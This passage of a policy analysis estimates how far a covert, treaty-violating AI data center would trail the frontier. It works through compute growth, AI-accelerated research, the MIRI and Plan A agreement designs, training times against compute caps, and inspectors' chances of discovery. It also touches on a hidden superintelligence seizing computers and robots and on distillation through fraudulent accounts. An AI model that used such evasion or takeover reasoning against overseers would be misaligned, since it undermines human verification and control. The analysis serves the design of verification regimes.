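The calculation uses the largest single site as a stand-in for the frontier, but companies own many sites. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, some forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, when the largest site has about one gigawatt. At roughly 10 MW per 10,000 H100e, 5 gigawatts is about 5 million H100e, or 50 times the hypothetical hidden facility. If a company could use all of that compute for one training run, the scale deficit would be about 20 months instead of 13.

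That is an upper limit, since a large share of a company's chips serve customers or run experiments. Company-wide growth rates are close to the single-site ones. Epoch AI expects each company's computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026 and its power 2.5-fold to threefold. Those rates raise the 13-month penalty to about 15 months. Using the growth in training compute, which Epoch AI puts at fivefold a year since 2020, raises it to about 17 months.

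A hidden program could also link its sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that breaks a ban on large training runs to spread the work out, and suggest that groups of as few as 5,000 chips might be able to train a model together. Each doubling of the program's total computing capacity takes 3.6 months off its lag, not counting any efficiency lost by linking the sites. Building two hidden facilities of 100,000 H100e each would therefore help the program more than finishing a single one three months sooner, but it would give inspectors two chances to find the program.

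### Limits on power and money

Growth at the frontier can't continue at this rate for long. If the largest site kept doubling its capacity every seven months and its power every ten, it would have almost 130 million H100e by December 2030, more than six times what chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025. It would draw about 29 gigawatts, about 36 times the average electricity use of San Diego. The 38-month lag for the hypothetical site depends on this extrapolation.

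Known projects point to slower growth in power. Epoch AI's ranking from November 2026 lists the largest site at 1,037 MW of IT power and the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. At that rate, power would double in about 16 months rather than ten, although a company could still announce or enlarge another site. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) also forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. The industry would then use about a quarter of the planned total.

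The evidence on whether financing is an obstacle is mixed. Epoch AI projected that spending on equipment and buildings by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would force them to borrow more or draw on reserves. But in a case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Across the industry, the computing power of new chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

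Slower growth reduces the lag only slightly because it has two opposing effects. If power doubles every 16 months and computing per megawatt keeps improving as before, the largest site's capacity doubles about every nine and a half months. The 13-month penalty then falls to between nine and ten months, but a tenfold scale deficit adds 14 months instead of 12, because the frontier took longer to grow by that factor. For the hypothetical site with up-to-date methods, the two effects nearly cancel, and the lag falls from 38 months to 36.

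### What a month of lag is worth

Diminishing returns don't change the number of months either, but they make those months matter less. If each doubling of effective compute improved models less than the one before, a program 13 months behind would still be 13 months behind, but its models would be closer to the frontier in capability.

Frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a 13-month lag is about 15 points and a 36-month lag about 42. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists the three leading models of September 2026 at 166, 164 and 162, so a 13-month lag would be almost four times the gap between first and third place.

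One current example suggests that a follower with good methods can stay fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, does as well on cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models did six or seven months earlier. At 0.275 doublings a month, that lag corresponds to a 3.5-fold deficit in effective compute. However, Z.ai isn't working in secret, and its lag may be longer in other fields.

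### When AI does the research

The growth rates above describe the past, and late in 2026 researchers found evidence that progress had sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

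The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, with the rest coming from other causes, such as more compute.

Several forecasters changed their views in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 below 4%. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically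 accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Frontier progress may compound, because better models could do more of the research and so produce better models sooner. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop this, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled roughly every month.

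There are good reasons for doubt. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. The AI Futures Project noted in August 2026 that an earlier METR study found AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

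Even if AI takes over the research, other constraints might still limit progress. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers would be less useful than one might expect from their number, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Epoch AI suspected in its February review that compute will be a strong bottleneck, since ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

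There is fairly good evidence that progress has sped up at one leading company, but much weaker evidence that the speedup will compound, because that prediction extrapolates from about a year of data to conditions nobody has observed. It is therefore reasonable for an analyst to calculate an alternative case with a doubled rate, but the formula can't handle the possibility that the rate keeps rising.

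Suppose effective compute at the frontier grew twice as fast, at 0.55 doublings a month, entirely because methods improved faster. Methods would then improve about 30-fold a year. In the 36-month example, a hidden facility with old chips and old methods would still be 36 months behind, but the gap in effective compute would be about 900,000-fold instead of 950-fold. If the state had new chips and the new methods leaked to it immediately, its lag would fall from 13 months to between six and seven. If the faster progress instead stayed inside the leading companies and the hidden program's methods improved only threefold a year, the lag would be about 25 months.

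Security at the leading companies therefore matters more as research speeds up. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. A hidden program could use a stolen model to speed up its own research, as far as its chips allowed.

The effect of the delay also depends on when it happens. If a state broke ground in December 2026, a data center in a disguised surface building would open around March 2029, and one in a new excavation around June 2031. On the forecast of Lifland and colleagues, both would open more than a year after AI had taken over frontier AI research, when a lag of even six months could mean a larger capability gap than several years did in the past.

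## Asking what the agreement does to the frontier

The lags calculated so far are based on the assumption that frontier developers continue as before, but an agreement may slow or stop them. If it stopped them completely, a site far too small to compete today could eventually train the best model in the world.

### A free, slowed or halted frontier

Suppose an agreement takes effect in December 2026, on the day work begins on the hypothetical site of 100,000 H100e. The site opens in December 2030, two years later than it would have without secrecy. If the agreement only requires companies to report their work, frontier progress may continue at its old rate. A stricter agreement might halve that rate, and a ban on more capable models would stop progress.

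An agreement that slows the growth of compute may also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and assume that investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. If so, an agreement that halved the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons. The model excludes rapid AI self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips, a possibility that was easier to set aside in 2025 than it is now.

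Calendar months are a poor unit for comparing these cases. Suppose the frontier stopped in December 2026 and the hidden program reached the November 2025 level in December 2030. The program would be 61 calendar months behind but only 13 months of progress behind. The table therefore converts each gap into months of progress at the pace before the agreement, when effective compute doubled every 3.6 months. "Old methods" are those of December 2026, and "current methods" are those the frontier uses when the site opens.

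| Frontier after December 2026 | Cost of the two-year delay, old methods | Cost of the delay, current methods | Total gap, old methods | Total gap, current methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 24 months | 12.5 months | 61 months | 38 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months | 37 months | 25 months |
| Halted | 0 | 0 | 13 months | 13 months |

If the agreement halts the frontier, the only lag left is the 13 months that come from the site's size, and the hidden program can make those up by training for longer. If the best legal model had used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days, a site with an eleventh of the chips would need about three years to perform the same number of operations. Grok 4's training run was much smaller, and 100,000 H100s could match it in about five months. The hidden program would therefore catch up between the spring of 2031 and the end of 2033, even if it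 never improved its methods, and would then move ahead of everyone. Using a disguised surface building, which takes about 27 months to build, would make both dates 21 months earlier.

If the frontier advanced at half speed, the largest site would still double its capacity every 14 months. A hidden site of fixed size would therefore keep falling further behind unless its methods improved faster than everyone else's.

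If the halt came in December 2028 instead, the frontier would advance for another two years first, and the gap on opening day would be 25 to 37 months rather than 13. The state would have more catching up to do, but the model it was trying to match would be more dangerous.

### What a training cap means in days

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed proposal for a halt. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Companies could keep running their existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

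A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s could break the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half its 8-bit rating. A training run might use 40% of the 16-bit capacity. The facility would then perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in 250,000 seconds.

| Training compute | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
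|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 18 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,500 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 8 years | 10 months |

These training times are about triple those implied by the earlier estimate for 100,000 H100e, which assumed 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilization. A program that trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would need half the time shown.

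The 16-chip limit fits the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP well, since someone just within the limit would need five years to reach the cap. But the cap alone offers almost no protection against a hidden facility. Even the smallest site in the range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would pass it within days of opening, so protection depends on finding the chips before then. A site that had just passed the cap would still be far from competitive. Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the cap allows, and a site of 10,000 H100s would need four years to match it with the same methods. A site ten times as large would need about five months, which makes the upper half of the range far more worrying than the lower half.

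### Plan A and its covert project

A different kind of agreement would let AI progress continue under supervision. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published on July 9, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal called Plan A. The AI Futures Project's website for the scenario presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast, but presents the account of what would happen after such a deal as a prediction.

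In the scenario, the two governments reach the deal in 2029. Each moves almost all its AI chips into data centers the other can audit, and both make all their AI research public. Astral Codex Ten explains that the two countries then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AI at that level to work on making more powerful AI safe.

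The project's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal. It estimates that China could collect 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, which doesn't account for the chance that someone later discovers the covert project.

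One branch of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research and development. The project therefore holds 0.25% of the world's stock, while the median estimate is 0.75%, or 1.5 million H100e. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 1.5% left untraced is slightly above the top of the 80% interval, so it's better read as a cautious limit than as the most likely amount. A state might plausibly conceal 100,000 H100e in one place, so it would need five such sites for the scenario's stock and 15 for the median.

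The project team thinks such a program would still be slow. The team's main concern is an intelligence explosion, the compounding progress that could follow once AI takes over AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to get through one. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research (Larsen, 2026), gives the most relevant assumption, which is that an intelligence explosion takes about six times as long with a tenth of the compute (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times).

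A rough calculation shows how that leads to a decade. Suppose a leading company's explosion would have taken one year with an illustrative 10 million H100e for research. A covert project with 500,000 has a twentieth of that, or 1.3 factors of ten less, so its explosion would take 6^1.3 years, or about ten. The ends of the interval give 5 to 15 years. With the median stock of 1.5 million, the central figure falls to about four and a half years, so the reassuring result depends a good deal on the state having only 500,000 chips. Larsen says that most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today, which also makes the capability lag hard to estimate.

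### Why Plan A lets compute grow

The plan calls for slowing AI down while building many more data centers, on the grounds that new methods leak to covert projects, unlike audited chips.

Plan A's growth figures show how much ground a hidden program could lose this way. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, the world's stock of compute in the scenario grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. A state whose site opened two years late in the early period would find the world's stock 25 times larger. That growth is equivalent to about 17 months of progress at the pace before the agreement. The same delay sets a program back 12.5 months with current methods and an unrestricted frontier. After 2034, the setback under Plan A would fall to about five months. Those figures assume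 that developers may use all the new chips to train better models, which the ceiling on capabilities would often prevent.

There are other reasons to prefer scaling up with chips over new algorithms. Davidson accepts that it is probably safer, because developers can run huge models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. More legal compute also makes a small hidden stock of chips less useful. In the discussion under the launch post, the AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a state little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has powerful AI too.

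The search also gets easier in the scenario. By 2040, the combination of reliable lie detectors and better ways of monitoring AI without exposing private data leaves little doubt that no covert project exists. This prediction depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, so it is weak evidence for an estimate covering the next few years.

### Stored-up compute and forbidden methods

Davidson objects that all this hardware becomes dangerous if the deal fails. Compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson cites the project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day.

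Plan A proposes to deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's AI industry. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy its data centers. Davidson doubts that they would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, along with a large part of its economy, and the cheater might already have copied its best model elsewhere.

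A hidden facility would weaken that threat further, because it would survive an exchange of strikes if nobody knew where it was. Its chips wouldn't be the only ones left, since both governments would also keep some in "cold storage" beyond the other's reach. But its 500,000 H100e would be a much larger share of the remaining compute than of the original 200 million.

Banned methods are a more immediate problem. Under Plan A, companies can study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A hidden program could read about the banned methods instead of having to rediscover them. Davidson points out that a state breaking the deal could start using all of them almost at once. The publication rule is meant to discourage research by preventing companies from keeping the results to themselves. But a commenter on the launch post reports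 that Romeo Dean, a co-author, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

Another commenter there doubts that they could. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its model slightly smarter. Rivals copy the technique before the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, has finished discussing it with the Indian regulator. The commenter guesses that such regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most. If so, under Plan A, methods at the frontier would improve at at least half speed, and chips perhaps at full speed. A hidden program would stay well behind the frontier but would keep getting new ideas from it.

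### Limiting the chips instead

The opposite design is to stop or reverse the growth of hardware. Davidson leans toward starting this way, because governments can easily build more chips later but will be reluctant to destroy chips they already have. But any progress the agreement permits would then come from software, which leaks. To reduce leaks, Davidson suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at large scale or only on the chips in legal data centers. Larsen lists "GPU arms control" among the serious alternatives and accepts that limiting compute might be easier to enforce than Plan A.

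One critic of Plan A proposes going much further. Governments would destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines needed to make more, and break up the teams that know how to build them. If the deal later failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again.

The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden site would matter much more. With everyone else's AI frozen or gone, a covert project with 100,000 GPUs might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 over the 2030s and, by 2040, be a few years from automating AI research. Colossus 2 is now eleven times the size of such a site, and a tenfold improvement in algorithms would nearly make up the difference.

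The critic thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would find such a project and that the other powers would then bomb it. The critic also argues that in a world without big data centers or many robots, a hidden superintelligence would first have to build factories, which others would notice, while under Plan A it could try to seize existing computers and robots. This reply seems fair about takeover. It is less convincing about detection, because the historical cases support a chance of discovery of roughly 10% to 30% a year, and they leave out any site that nobody found.

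MIRI's design falls between these two. It keeps existing chips in use under supervision and depends on locating them early. In a reply to the objection that states would cheat, MIRI predicts that inspectors would find the vast majority of existing chips and almost all new ones. The reply's guess is that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would go undetected.

MIRI's guess is far lower than the AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million, mostly because it assumes an earlier date. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so MIRI's guess is 0.05% to 2.5% of the stock, a range that contains the AI Futures Project's whole interval when that is also expressed as a share. Neither estimate is based on a test of a real search. Still, if the share of chips that stays hidden is about the same, a tenfold increase in the world's chips before an agreement means ten times as many hidden chips. This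 is a strong reason to count chips early, whatever the agreement later does with them.

Restricting research is harder. MIRI cites a study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds needed less than 10²² FLOP of experiments. Chip controls alone would therefore have blocked only about a third of them. Inspectors would partly make up for this by checking that training runs above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips used only methods from an approved list. A hidden program would then have to test new methods at scale on its own chips.

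MIRI also hopes to watch the people involved. Its author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. That argument assumed that humans were still doing nearly all of the research, and the reply acknowledges that verification would get harder if AI took over the research. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 suggest that this shift has begun. A program that had a capable model before the halt could use copies of it for research that the program's human experts no longer dared to do.

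Nobody outside a hidden program would know how far it had got, and the uncertainty would grow with every year of a halt. International authorities could respond by running an official "shadow" project, a closely supervised program with about as many chips as they thought a cheater might have. Its measurements would replace much of the guesswork in an estimate like this one. But it would also deliberately develop what the agreement exists to prevent, and MIRI's author is undecided about the idea.

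### What a patient violator gains

Better methods help a hidden program under either design, because they let its existing chips do more each year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find compute efficiency gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Four twofold gains would make the program's chips sixteen times as effective, more than making up for a data center an eleventh the size of Colossus 2.

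A program with too few chips may therefore do best to wait. For example, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep 10,000 H100s busy for eight years, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would keep 100,000 busy for just as long. If methods improve by a factor r each year and the program waits t years before starting, either run takes 8/rᵗ years. The table shows the wait that gives the earliest finish at each rate of improvement. The two middle rates correspond to the AI Futures Project's suggestion of a 10- to 100-fold gain over ten years of secret work, and threefold a year is the usual estimate of recent progress.

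| Improvement in methods | Wait | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 1.26-fold a year (10-fold in a decade) | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 1.58-fold a year (100-fold in a decade) | 2.8 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold a year | 2.0 years | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |

Under a strict halt on research, the small site would have to wait five to seven years. It could finish in under three if the rest of the world kept publishing at the recent pace. Under Plan A, the wait would depend on how well regulators held algorithms back, but the legal frontier would keep advancing while the hidden program worked. Under a halt, the program would progress more slowly, and nobody else would be advancing.

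The same trend loosens a fixed cap on legal training. If methods improve threefold a year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match Grok 4's effective compute in less than six years. At tenfold a decade, it would take 27 years. So a cap on compute stops the frontier only if research slows down too, or if governments keep lowering the cap. Astral Codex Ten points out that lowering it eventually stops working, because once an ordinary university's computers could train a dangerous model, anyone might be hiding enough hardware, and states that distrust each other could not verify any agreement. Plan A gives this as one reason to finish its work within a decade or two.

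A violator that waits for better methods loses chips to wear. A commenter in the Plan A discussion believes that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If a hidden site lost a fifth of its chips each year and couldn't replace them, a tenfold improvement in methods over a decade would barely maintain its effective compute (1.26 × 0.8 ≈ 1.01). With a 100-fold improvement, its effective compute would still grow 27% a year. At the 5% to 10% annual failure rates suggested earlier, it would grow in both cases, and chips kept switched off until the methods were ready would presumably last longer. MIRI's author knows of no good estimate of how quickly AI chips wear out, although the rate could determine whether a small hidden stock becomes less or more dangerous during a long halt.

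## Judging whether the finished site could field a competitive model

"Competitive" can mean three things, and a hidden program can meet one standard while failing another. Parity means its model matches the best model of the day. Usefulness means the model is close enough to the frontier to matter militarily or economically. Crossing a danger threshold means the model has a specific capability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, and this threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances.

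Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, trailed the best American models in a cyberattack test but still passed a danger threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had it attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. This is a fairly low threshold, since the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

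Usefulness is harder to measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. According to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. It thought they could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, though their energy use and slow responses had kept armed forces from adopting them widely.

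Followers can pass a danger threshold within months of the leader. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. By September an American developer had found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete software exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China. Z.ai's model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Researchers at Epoch AI then used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

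If any state can download a model that passes a threshold, an analyst can't use that threshold to judge what a hidden facility adds. The analyst should choose thresholds that only closed models have passed, or that no model has passed yet.

### From switching on to a finished model

Build times cover only the period until the chips are running, and the first model comes months later. Engineers must first commission the cluster by finding faulty parts and getting the network working reliably. Researchers then run small experiments to settle the model's design, carry out the main training run, and finish with post-training.

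Colossus 1 gives a rough idea of the total time from a running data center to a released model. Its first 100,000 H100e were running by September 2024. xAI introduced its Grok 3 models less than six months after that, in February 2025, and Grok 4 about ten months after the chips were running, in July 2025. Epoch AI's data doesn't show where xAI trained either model, so these intervals may not reflect how long it took to produce a model at Colossus 1. xAI's team had also trained large models before.

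The length of the main run is easier to calculate. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, some of them speculative, and again assumes that the chips sustain 40% of their 16-bit speed. It compares a hidden facility of 100,000 H100s with Huawei's slightly smaller site at Horinger.

| Model | Training compute | 100,000 H100s | Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 days | 2.1 days |
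| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP | 19 days | 24 days |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 5 months | 6 months |

A program that wanted the best model its site could produce would probably train for three to five months. Adding one month for commissioning, one or two for experiments and one or two for post-training gives a total of 6 to 10 months, with a central estimate of 8. Companies publish little about the stages before and after the main run, so those additions are rough estimates, but the total is consistent with the Colossus dates. A state could shorten the total by running the experiments on a smaller site during construction.

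In the hypothetical case, where a site of 100,000 H100e opens in December 2030, the calculated lag was 38 months with up-to-date methods. If the hidden program then takes eight months to produce a model, it finishes 46 months after the frontier first had equivalent effective compute. Frontier developers also need time to turn a new site into a model, so if they take eight months too, the hidden program's model is still 38 months behind theirs. Only time beyond what frontier developers take adds to the lag, so a less experienced team that took 12 months would trail by 42 months.

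The same calculation gives these results for the three kinds of site, assuming that work begins in December 2026, methods are current, both sides need eight months after switching on, and no agreement slows the frontier:

| Kind of site | Opens | First model | Lag behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface building with a cover purpose | March 2029 | November 2029 | 27 months |
| Existing underground space | June 2029 | February 2030 | 28 months |
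| New excavation | June 2031 | February 2032 | 41 months |

None of these sites would produce a model close to the frontier at the time. But the model from the disguised surface building would match the frontier of about August 2027, so it would pass any threshold that frontier models have already passed. Inspectors could also find the site after it opens. At a 20% annual chance of discovery, they have a further 14% chance of doing so before the model is finished.

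### Testing the formula on developers with fewer chips

Chinese developers provide a check on the formula because they have far fewer chips than American developers and outsiders constantly test their models. Bogaart and colleagues report, using Epoch AI's import data, that 72% of the computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e (90% interval: 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or roughly an eighth of the world's total. Chinese companies rent a large part of that capacity remotely.

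The gap between the largest sites is wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, expect Horinger, at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, to remain far behind until at least 2028. Huawei's documents indicate that it equipped the campus with servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first operating building to June 2025, and expects the campus to pass 100,000 H100e in late December 2026. That would be 38 months after clearing, more than a year longer than the open baseline, even though the campus wasn't built in secret. A larger Chinese campus, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100e, or about a ninth of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry.

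With up-to-date methods, the formula converts Horinger's deficit into a lag of 14 months. The sevenfold difference between the two countries' shares of compute gives a lag of about 10 months. Most measured lags are shorter than either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on December 3 had a score that a public closed model first reached 93 days earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison using only cybersecurity tests. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine benchmarks, including two whose questions developers couldn't have seen.

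| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Best open-weight models (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 (CAISI) | May 2026 | 8 months |
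| Best Chinese models (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

The formula also overstates the lag of an individual model, Kimi K2.5. The model used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, which the formula converts into a lag of 13 months. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, so the two points add a little under two months, for a total lag of about seven months.

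Compute isn't the only thing that matters, since Amazon has plenty of chips and its open-weight model trails twice as far as Moonshot's. The formula may also underestimate algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the predicted lags fall to between seven and nine months, close to the longer measurements. The disguised surface building's lag would then fall from 27 months to 17, and the new excavation's from 41 to 27.

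### Why followers stay close

Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, US investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect output from American models. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testified that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company had all accused China of this. A secret program could do the same as long as companies sell access to their best models. But developers are getting better at blocking suspicious accounts, and distillation seems to work less well for the hardest skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity. On 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code,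 Kimi K3 never succeeded in running code of its choice, while the most capable models did so about 20 times.

A secret program could still use published methods unless the agreement restricted publication. But papers leave out much of what researchers know from experience, and China has tried to recruit people with that knowledge from abroad. A secret program would have trouble recruiting openly, and its staff couldn't talk freely with researchers elsewhere.

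Concentrating chips can also make up for having fewer of them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether at least one Chinese developer can assemble enough chips to match American training runs. A hidden program would concentrate its chips by design. The paper predicted that China could keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, but no Chinese site of that size is publicly known yet. A secret program would, however, lose the benefit of competition. The measured lag is for the best of several companies' models, while a secret program might have only one team and one attempt.

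Some of the closeness probably comes from the tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American institutes reported that it was far behind in cyberattacks. Cloutier and colleagues warn that a single set of tests can mislead when analysts compare models of different ages, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI's four-month average also depends on the method, since the average gap in score was eight points, or about seven months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

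Six to nine months therefore seems a better estimate of the present lag than three. Tests that favor a follower make its model look closer to the leader's without improving it, so they would not help a secret program.

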